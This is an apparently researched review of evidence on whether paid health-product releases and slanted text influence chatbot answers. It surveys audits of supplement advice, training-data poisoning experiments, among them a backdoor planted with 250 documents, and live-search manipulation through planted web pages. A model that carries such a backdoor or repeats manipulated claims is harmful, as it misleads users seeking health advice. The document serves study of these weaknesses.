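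Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, put the same 180 questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which searched the web before answering. Depending on the mode, Copilot called the supplement effective in 29% to 48% of its answers, and only 32% to 36% of all its answers were correct. The physicians had found three of the 180 combinations effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure.

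If the physicians' assessments were the same in both studies, at least 15 of GPT-4o's 18 "effective" answers were wrong, as were at least 83 of the 86 from Copilot's balanced mode. Most of GPT-4o's other errors must have been mix-ups between "uncertain" and "not effective", so its 41% error rate doesn't mean that it promoted supplements 41% of the time. Most of the errors in Copilot's balanced mode, however, were endorsements.

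Many of ChatGPT's cautious answers still sounded encouraging. It used phrases such as "may help" in 297 of 360 answers. One began, "Garlic may have some potential effects on obesity and weight management."

Both studies appeared recently but tested old systems. The GPT-4 and Copilot answers date from 2023 and the GPT-4o answers from September 2024, and all are in Japanese. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions in Thai, also found poor performance on dietary and herbal supplements, but it included only four questions in that category.

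Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a newer audit of the links six chatbots gave when asked whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 24% for ChatGPT, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

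About one in six of the commercial links led to clinics selling a behavioural therapy for autism that the researchers hadn't asked about. They believe those clinics had published pages about stem cells just to appear in related searches.

These links show which pages a chatbot cites, not what its model learned in training, and an answer can cite a seller without endorsing the treatment. News media made up another 11.9% of the links, but as with Dolma, the source categories don't count paid articles separately. In the Copilot study, the researchers counted news sites and even manufacturers' websites as verified sources.

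None of these audits measures how often people receive bad advice about products in practice. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that only the company running a chatbot can see its conversations, so outside researchers have to make up questions or borrow them from forums. The newest models named in the audits, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and the results may not hold for later models.

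### How to look for paid releases in a corpus

None of these studies identifies the paid releases in a corpus and links them to a model's answers, so the evidence that advertorials influence what models say about health products is still indirect. Researchers could study the link directly with existing tools, at least for models with public training data.

WIMBD finds documents that contain chosen keywords, so a researcher could use it to find those that mention both a product and a condition. Another tool, infini-gram, counts exact phrases of any length, using a sorted index of every position in the corpus to avoid rereading all the text. It could count the datelines and source lines of paid releases. To find copies that have neither, the researcher could search for distinctive sentences from known releases. An exact search would still miss rewritten articles, so someone would need to compare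 a sample of the remaining documents with the original releases.

The next step would be to calculate the support ratio with and without paid text. If $p$ paid documents and $u$ unpaid documents support a claim, and $c$ documents oppose it, the two ratios are

$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{p + u}{p + u + c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\text{unpaid}} = \frac{u}{u + c}.$$

With 60 paid supporters, 20 unpaid supporters and 40 opponents, the share of supporters is 67% with the paid text ($r_{\text{all}}$) and 33% without it ($r_{\text{unpaid}}$). The researcher would then question a model trained on that corpus, with search switched off and the wording varied. If answers across many products followed $r_{\text{all}}$ more closely than $r_{\text{unpaid}}$, that would be evidence that paid text influences the model's answers.

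The study would need at least a hundred claims, preferably including many whose two ratios differ widely. The British register of rejected health claims could supply some.

OLMoTrace, also from the Allen Institute, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long passages that match the training data word for word. If a model praised a supplement in a sentence that appeared only in a company's releases, the match would be a strong clue to where the wording came from. Most answers will be harder to trace, because a model can reword a claim it learned from an advertorial, and a stock phrase such as "supports healthy joints" may match thousands of unrelated pages.

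These tools also need an index of the training data, which most commercial developers don't publish. Even an open index can disappear, as the RedPajama one did while Jia and colleagues were still working. And a corpus search can show only a correlation between paid text and a model's answers. To show that the releases caused the answers, researchers would have to change the training text and train a model on it.

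## What happens when slanted text is deliberately added to training?

Several teams have changed a model's training text and measured the effect, though none used advertorials. Different teams inserted medical misinformation, praise for one of two rival companies, scripted government news, or false Facebook posts. All compared the altered model with one trained without the slanted text, because extra training on almost anything changes a model's answers somewhat.

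The experiments differ most in the share of training text that was slanted. In some, that share was far larger than one seller could achieve, so a large effect may be weak evidence of what a single campaign could do.

### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

In the 2025 study closest to the subject of health products, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on a popular training dataset by planting false medical information in it. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that even a small amount of false information can produce a harmful model.

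NYU Langone, a New York medical centre whose researchers took part in the study, reports a "significantly greater risk of medical harm" when the added text made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in every 100,000. If "significantly" is meant statistically, the increase was unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still have been small.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, mention two strengths of the study's design: matched models trained without the misinformation, and clinical reviewers who judged the harm in generated passages without knowing which model had produced them.

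Standard tests may not reveal this kind of damage. The trade article *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* describes the team's screening method (covered in a later section) as a replacement for existing benchmarks, which suggests that those benchmarks had missed the problem. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar when they taught a 9-billion-parameter model false capital cities. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam of about 14,000 questions, fell by 4.39 percentage points, but accuracy fell almost as much in a matched model that had learned the true capitals. The false content accounted for only 0.31 points of the drop, which could easily be chance.

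Alber and colleagues planted false and potentially dangerous medical information, while a typical advertorial exaggerates weak evidence for a product that may be harmless. A reviewer looking for medical harm might approve an answer that wrongly says a height supplement works. The study shows that a small share of false medical text can affect a model, but not how much marketing it takes to make a model endorse a pill.

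### Praise for one of two rivals

Graf and colleagues tested text closer to advertising. They estimated how many planted comments reach a corpus, and also measured how such comments affect a model trained on them. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. One text recommended Pfizer's vaccine to people who wanted fewer side effects. For each pair of rivals, they used 40 of these texts in pretraining and kept 20 for testing.

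The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and varied the share of slanted tokens from 0.001% to 0.1%. To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. On this ranking measure of belief, a model with no preference would score about 50%. They then instruction-tuned the models, the first step of post-training, and tested them again.

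The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without the slanted texts. Each figure is an average over all three pairs of rivals, so none measures the preference for Pfizer alone.

| Model size and slanted share | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million parameters, 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
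| 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. A dose a hundred times smaller produced more than half of that increase. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, even though the researchers used general safety and chat examples that were not chosen to counter the slant. The remaining two or three points could be noise, because there were only 20 test texts for each pair of rivals.

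The layout of the slanted texts also mattered. The figures above come from texts written as a chat between a user and an assistant, but the researchers also tested a version with "Q" and "A" labels and one with no labels. Before instruction tuning, all three versions shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points at the highest dose. Afterwards, the chat and Q&A versions still had an effect of just over 2 points, while the unlabelled version scored 0.3 points below the clean model. In the smallest model, however, 9.0 points of the effect from unlabelled text remained after tuning.

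An advertorial most resembles the unlabelled version, but even that version was a question followed by a direct answer. Ordinary article prose might carry over to a chatbot's answers even less. If a seller ended an article with a list of frequently asked questions, that list would be closer to the labelled versions.

The amount of repetition was also unrealistic. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest. If slanted texts average 50 tokens and make up 0.1% of that total, they appear about a million times, or 26,000 times for each of the 40 texts. Even at the lowest dose, each text would appear about 260 times. Deduplication would remove most repeats of a press release long before they reached that number, although short comments on otherwise different pages are harder to catch.

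### Scripted news in a web corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) studies text that spreads much like a paid release. China's Publicity Department scripts news articles, and the central government instructs party and commercial newspapers to print them. The paper traces this text from a web corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

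The researchers collected about 530,000 scripted articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They compared both sets with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived mainly from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences with a quantity called cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, it equals

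$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{a\,b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and $m$ is the number they share. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. When two assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

This measure finds copies that deduplication can miss. If a 2,400-word page contains a pasted 600-word release, their cosine similarity is about 0.5, well above the threshold for a match. Their Jaccard index, which deduplication software estimates, is only 0.25, too low for the software to treat them as near-copies. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, and most of the matched documents shared only some passages with the state's text. The same method could find pieces of paid releases that no longer have a dateline or source line.

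About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword. By comparison, 0.13% of the corpus matched text from Chinese Wikipedia.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers may have missed some official sites, so the true share could be higher. Still, blocking every domain on their lists would have removed only about one match in eight. Blocking a list of wire services and newspapers could similarly miss paid releases that other sites have copied.

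### Does training on scripted news change answers?

To test the effect on a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese text before. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, with state-coordinated text excluded.

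The researchers instruction-tuned every version in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the answer from the model that had it about half the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers more favourable to China than the original model's almost 80% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how much more favourable they were. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic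 country".

The two controls would also be useful in a study of advertorials. A model trained on advertorials for a supplement might describe the supplement more favorably just because its training data contained more text about it. To separate the effect of marketing from that of the topic, researchers would also need to train one model on independent articles about the same supplement and another on unrelated health pages.

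An anonymous *Nature* referee objected that the experiment was unlike real training. Commercial developers mix state text with neutral and critical text, but this model trained almost entirely on state text, and did so near the end of training, when new material tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and present it as evidence of a plausible mechanism. The main result held in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect was weaker when they did the instruction tuning in Chinese.

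The researchers also looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. They gave GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state text, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. In another test, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and English, and research assistants compared the answers without knowing the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries.

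These results are consistent with state text influencing commercial models, but people writing in Chinese may also express more favourable views of China for other reasons. Researchers could run a similar comparison on a supplement that companies advertise heavily in one language and barely in another, although that comparison would have the same weakness.

### Which conditions does a product campaign meet?

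Waight and colleagues expect companies and other large institutions to be able to influence models in the same way. They suggest that the influence will be strongest when an institution

1. produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content;
2. phrases its key ideas very consistently;
3. writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country.

A product campaign easily meets the second condition. Syndication repeats a seller's exact words, and separate sellers may use the same figures, as they did for green coffee.

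Whether a campaign meets the first condition depends on how narrow the topic is. TruHeight could plausibly have written or paid for much of the early text about TruHeight, but not much of the text about how children grow. Unlike a supplement company, the Chinese state can censor critics as well as publish its own account. A seller has to rely on critics taking no interest, which may be enough for an obscure product.

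Most campaigns fail the third condition because they are in English, which is the best-represented language in training data and is written by people all over the world. A campaign in a smaller language would come closer to meeting it. An invented brand name might have a similar effect even in English, because few people other than the seller have a reason to use it. This is speculation, since Waight and colleagues compared languages, not brands.

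The researchers also tested a health topic, childhood vaccine schedules, to see whether the pattern extends beyond state media. They collected 1,128 official recommendations on vaccine timing from 59 countries. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should get each dose.

The models most often answered with the American schedule. Even for doses that a country schedules differently, they gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. GPT-4o was more likely to give the age on a country's own schedule if few people elsewhere spoke the language. The estimated chance that it would do so was 8% for a country with 60% of a language's speakers and 17% for a country with 98%.

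This is a correlation, and vaccine schedules aren't advertising, but it shows how hard it can be for a small body of text to change the usual answer to a health question, even when the text is official and consistently worded. A seller would face the same difficulty with an English claim about a well-known ingredient, but might not with a claim about a new brand, because there may be no usual answer to replace.

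### The story can outlast the number

Tian and Rizoiu examined which parts of a false claim a model keeps. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers briefly trained a Qwen3.5 model further on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other versions on corrected passages or neutral text instead. They repeated the training three times for each kind of text and gave each resulting model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and only two mentioned arson.

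The models trained on the false posts produced 15 answers out of 36 stating that police had made arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after the corrected passages. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. The effect varied a lot between training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote passages that paired either number (24 or 183) with either description (people arrested for arson or people charged over deliberately lit fires).

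| Passages used in training | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 67% |
| 24 people, charged | 0% |
| 183 people, charged | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the pattern is clear. Models learned that people had been arrested for arson when the training text used the word "arrested", whether or not its number was right. Models trained on the inflated number with the word "charged" repeated the figure 183 in 42% of answers, but none of their answers stated that anyone had been arrested for arson.

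Marketing claims also combine a number with a description. TruHeight's releases gave figures such as 86% and 32%, and called the products "clinically proven". A model might fail to reproduce either figure and still tell a parent that the supplement is clinically proven. Searching the model's answers only for the numbers would miss this. The experiment also suggests that correcting a figure is not enough if the article keeps the misleading description.

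Forgetting a number doesn't necessarily fix decisions based on it either. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true answer, 24, is below both. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The posts didn't cause all of these errors, because the models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong.

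### When the answer and the decision disagree

A shopping agent can act on a claim without stating it. Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game about capital cities to test how stating a claim relates to acting on it. They trained eight models on false statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

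In the game, a model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games. A model can therefore give a false answer nearly every time someone asks directly, yet rarely act on it. Some models that preferred the true capital in direct tests still gave answers that led to the false one.

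Further training on the truth corrected the direct answers more reliably than the decisions. In one set of runs, models were trained on false statements in place of the true ones, then later on the truth. They then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but found it in only 10.8% of games. Models that had never learned the false capitals found it in 88.4% of games after the same extra training. When the models that had learned the false capitals failed, they usually picked an unrelated city rather than the false capital.

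The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, those models still found the true capital in 82.7% of games. That setup is more like the web, where advertorials add to the other text about a product. A web crawl that picks up a regulator's findings might correct what a chatbot says about a supplement before it fully corrects what a shopping agent buys. This is a guess, because the experiment involved capitals and an artificial game.

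### Why 250 documents isn't a threshold for belief

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. This well-known result seems to imply that a seller needs very few articles.

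Each planted document contained normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the pretraining data. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but with 100, no model learned to do this. The number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training tokens, since 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

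The trigger helps explain why. It is a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus teaches the model what should follow it. A health claim has competition. If $k$ planted documents answer a question one way, and a fraction $f$ of the corpus's $N$ other documents gives the opposite answer, the support ratio for the planted answer is

$$\frac{k}{k + fN}.$$

For the trigger, $f$ is zero, so the ratio is 100% at any corpus size. If one document in a million disputes a health claim, 250 planted documents give a ratio of 96% in a corpus of 10 million documents, but only 20% in a corpus of a billion. The number 250 therefore doesn't carry over to claims that other people write about.

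The formula also leaves out the minimum number of examples that a model evidently needs before it learns anything from them. The 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor also had no competition, so competition can't explain the failure. The minimum probably depends on what the model has to learn. In the fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to believe a false claim.

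An obscure brand name resembles the trigger more closely, since few other documents mention it. But a question about a new supplement shares most of its wording with questions about other supplements, and the model will have learned something from those. Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, and Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British research institutes, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules. Souly and colleagues tested these models without any instruction tuning. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

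Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so some of their models were trained on similar amounts of slanted text in very different proportions. This allows a rough check on whether the number of slanted documents also matters more than their share of the training text when a model learns a preference. The token counts here are calculated from 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Slanted share | Slanted tokens | Change before tuning | Change after |
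|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Before instruction tuning, the amount of slanted text predicts the effect well, while a tenfold difference in its share of the training data matters little. This may be because few web pages say outright that one of the two companies is better, so a larger corpus adds few competing claims. A seller could therefore influence a large model's preferences without adding more text as the training data grows, at least on a question that few others write about.

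But 260,000 tokens is about 5,000 of Graf and colleagues' short texts. The smallest amount they tried, about 500 texts, raised the score by only 3 points, and 1.8 of those points remained after instruction tuning. Nothing in their results suggests that 250 texts would be enough to change what a chatbot tells its users.

### How do the doses compare with real marketing?

The next table compares the doses. The last row is for a hypothetical product whose 12 surviving releases average 800 tokens each, in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

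| Slanted text | Share of training tokens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news (Waight and colleagues) | 100% in the scripted-news version | Extra pretraining |
| False bushfire posts (Tian and Rizoiu) | 1.76% | Short extra training |
| Praise for one rival (Graf and colleagues) | 0.001% to 0.1% | Pretraining |
| Medical misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | 0.001% | Pretraining |
| Backdoor, largest model (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00016% | Pretraining |
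| Hypothetical product | 0.0000006% | Pretraining |

The share alone can be misleading. The bushfire passages made up a far larger share than Graf and colleagues' texts, but totaled only about 4,500 tokens. They probably had a strong effect because they came close together at the end of training. The 12 releases would be scattered across pretraining, so the effect of each one could fade before the model reached the next.

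The seller of the hypothetical product would need about 19,000 releases to reach the 0.001% dose that Alber and colleagues used, and all of them would have to survive filtering and deduplication. No single brand is likely to manage this with paid releases alone.

A claim that many people repeat can reach that dose, however. Jia and colleagues estimated that Dolma contains 27,000 documents supporting ivermectin as a treatment for COVID. At 800 tokens each, they would make up about 0.0009% of the corpus, which is almost the same dose. The 330 documents supporting magnet therapy for arthritis would make up only 0.00001%. But Dolma has more documents critical of ivermectin than supporting it, and few critical of magnet therapy.

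## How much do later training and live web search change the answer?

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, general instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference. Post-training can also create preferences that nobody planted. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud providers. Parikh asked them to name a brand, choose one or recommend one, and in a fourth version asked for a recommendation and then followed up with "Which one would you pick?"

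| Question | Categories where the models' favourite differed from the brand they named | Answers matching the brand the model itself had named |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 of 42 | 31% |

When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models mostly answered Nike, but when picking one, they chose Brooks. They also switched from Chrome to Firefox and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. Most switches were from a market leader to a smaller brand with a specialist following, and models from different companies tended to switch to the same brand.

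The famous brand a model had named still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists. When the brand was on the list, the model picked it 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected if it chose at random.

### A preference with almost no brands behind it

To find out when the switch happens, Parikh tested three open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B, after each stage of their training. The stage that mattered most was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. If $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one, DPO reduces

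$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+)}{P_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{P(y^-)}{P_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $P_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answers. The model's parameters affect everything it writes, so the shift can spread to subjects that none of the pairs mention.

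Parikh gave each model short lists containing both the brand that the 102 models usually named and the brand they usually picked. Training on example answers, the stage before DPO, changed the preference between the two only slightly. DPO then shifted it towards the picked brand by 24 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B.

The preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's answer pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories where the model's favourite had changed. The better answer named the brand the model picked first in three pairs, and the worse answer did so in one. Favourites also changed for things other than brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B had a 5% chance of picking pesto before post-training and a 67% chance after DPO.

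Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu 3 towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points. But the 90% interval runs from 2 to 14, and Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating. The timing is also less certain because the main figures measure probabilities rather than written answers. When Parikh had OLMo 3 7B write out its picks from lists, the share for the picked brand rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then reached 42% after the final stage.

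These results count against the idea that more mentions simply bring more recommendations. Nike presumably appears in far more web text than Brooks, although Parikh didn't count mentions in any corpus. The kind of text a brand appears in may matter as well as the amount. Before any post-training, Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Advertorials are often written as advice, so a mention in one might do more for a product than a mention in a report on the company's share price, though nobody has tested this.

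The findings don't apply well to an obscure supplement. None of the 26 categories is a health product, and the brands that gained were already well known. A new pill would first have to become known enough for the model to list it. The findings also concern how a model chooses between brands, which is a different question from a parent asking whether TruHeight works.

### A false claim in 24 hours

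Live search can put a claim into an answer without any training. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described publishing a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He ranked himself first, based on a contest that never took place. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) repeated the claim within a day, but Claude did not.

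The chatbots probably searched the live web and built their answers from what they found, which is the explanation Ticong (2026) gives in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. Gizmodo instead blamed companies for feeding unvetted web pages into their models, but a day is far too short to crawl a page, train a model on it and release the model.

Germain also found companies already doing this. According to Gizmodo, a brand of cannabis gummies had got AI to describe its products as "free from side effects", which is untrue. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came directly from press releases for the clinics that ranked highly. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain added that reviews of one medical product had come from a fake study that a company put online, and that some financial answers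 drew on sponsored content. These hand-picked cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show promotional text reaching users by the same route as the US$80 release for *Get Found*.

A second planted page, a rival ranking by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, had less effect, and the chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain guesses that this was because other pages had repeated the original claim by then, including the BBC's own article debunking it. If so, an article debunking a supplement could at first help the seller's claim to rank. But later coverage seems to have corrected the error. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT on the subject, its answer described the championship as fake and linked to some of the follow-up articles.

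Marketers sell a version of this technique. PPC Land (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes how Evan Bailyn's firm places what it calls a "brand authority statement" about a client on at least ten websites, usually owned by other clients. Calling a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica" on several company blogs can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first answer for people with sciatica. Bailyn has an interest in making the method sound effective, but he also said his firm failed to stop ChatGPT from associating one client with China, because major media had already reported the company's origins.

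Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the newspaper that a model is easier to sway on a subject it has less information about. If so, a model would be easier to sway about a new supplement than about a well-studied ingredient, as it is in training.

### What Google says and what it has changed

After AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce in 2024, Google told reporters that the errors came from "generally very uncommon queries" (Fortune, 2024). In *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, Google attributed some errors to "data voids", subjects on which the web has little good material.

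That describes the hot dog page well, but it is less reassuring about health products. A new supplement's name is almost by definition a data void, and the seller writes most of the first pages about it. The seller's advertising also prompts people to search for the name. Searches for any one product may be rare, but there are a great many products.

When Germain contacted the companies in 2026, they said they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Search Engine Land reports that the policy had defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly", and that it now also covers attempts to manipulate AI responses. Sites that break the rules can rank lower in the results or disappear from them. Google described the change as a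 clarification of rules it already enforced, so it may not have changed much in practice. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google also warned against self-serving listicles that spring.

Google's site reputation policy seems the most relevant rule for ordinary paid releases, but it largely exempts them. The policy targets outside content that appears on a trusted site mainly to borrow the site's ranking. Google's spam policies list press release services and advertorials meant for a publication's own readers as examples of what it allows. Google would probably act against an unsigned article on a business publication's website that promotes CBD oil, carries no commercial disclosure and duplicates a seller's text. A separate rule requires paid links to carry a tag that stops them from improving the seller's ranking. A release could meet both rules and still make a false claim about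 a supplement, because the rules cover placement and links, not evidence.

Google's penalties for breaking its site reputation policy stopped affecting results shown in the European Economic Area on 30 August, according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). EU regulators had objected that Google was demoting news publishers that carried content from commercial partners, according to Euronext. Google may instead rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site. The CBD article could therefore stay in European results while Google demotes it elsewhere. Google has said that its AI search features rely on its main ranking systems, so the same difference might appear in AI answers.

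### Telling training and search apart

A user who reads that a supplement is "clinically proven" usually can't tell whether the phrase came from the model's training or from a live web search, but researchers can check in several ways.

| Test | Evidence of training | Evidence of live search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | The claim remains | The claim disappears | With search on, the model may not search |
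| Use an invented brand | A real name does better on the same text | The model repeats claims about a name it can't have learned | An invented name may look odd |
| Compare dates | None, since search can find old pages too | The claim first appeared after the training data ends | Only works for new claims |
| Read the cited pages | No page the model fetched contains the claim | A fetched page contains the claim | The model may have known it already |

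Dates are the clearest way to tell whether a model learned a claim in training or found it by searching, but they don't always help. In the releases covered above, TruHeight first called itself the top-selling children's supplement brand on TikTok Shop in August 2026. A model whose training data ends before the claim appeared could repeat it only by searching or guessing. The phrase "clinically proven" was in a February 2024 release, so its date can't show whether a recent model learned it in training or found it by searching.

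The search test needs a record of what the model actually did. Parikh let Claude Opus 5.5 search the web while it answered the brand questions, and it searched in none of the 42 categories. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a *Wired* test in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, news that a search would have turned up. If a model searches in a share $s$ of its answers, and searching changes the rate of some claim by $d$ in those answers, a comparison of search on with search off will show only

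$$s \times d.$$

If live search made a model 20 percentage points more likely to endorse a pill, but the model searched in 44% of its answers, the measured effect across all answers would be 8.8 points.

### An audit that combined the tests

The 44% was measured for Gemini 3.6 Flash in a November 2026 audit, *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026). The researchers put 80 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty to Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Perplexity's Sonar, with search on and off. They asked each question ten times in each setting, on its own and after each of three descriptions of the buyer, for 19,200 answers in total. With search on, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of its answers and Sonar in all of them. The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for it on Google.

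Popular brands had about the same advantage with live search on or off. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 with search off and 0.89 more with it on. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.07, so live search barely helped less popular brands as a group.

Popular brands get more coverage on websites, so training and search could each favour them independently. The recommendations therefore did not necessarily come from training when the models searched. An average across 1,159 brands can also hide changes in which small brands appear, and those changes matter to a supplement seller with only one brand.

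The researchers therefore looked at what the models searched for. GPT-5.5 writes its first search before it sees any web page, and the questions named no brands, so any brand in that search must come from training. In travel, 45% of the mentioned brands in the most popular fifth appeared in that first search, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The other two sectors showed no significant difference.

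The pages the models found evidently mattered too. When two answers to the same question came from similar searches, they shared more sources and, to almost the same degree, more brands. At least one returned page included the brand's name for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's brand mentions, 97.3% of Sonar's and 60.9% of Gemini's, though the researchers couldn't check another quarter of Gemini's mentions.

Cited links can make a learned preference look like a search result. A model might learn a supplement's name from old advertorials, later search for that name, find the seller's latest release and cite it. Someone who checked only the link would attribute the recommendation to live search, even though the model might never have searched for that brand without the old advertorials.

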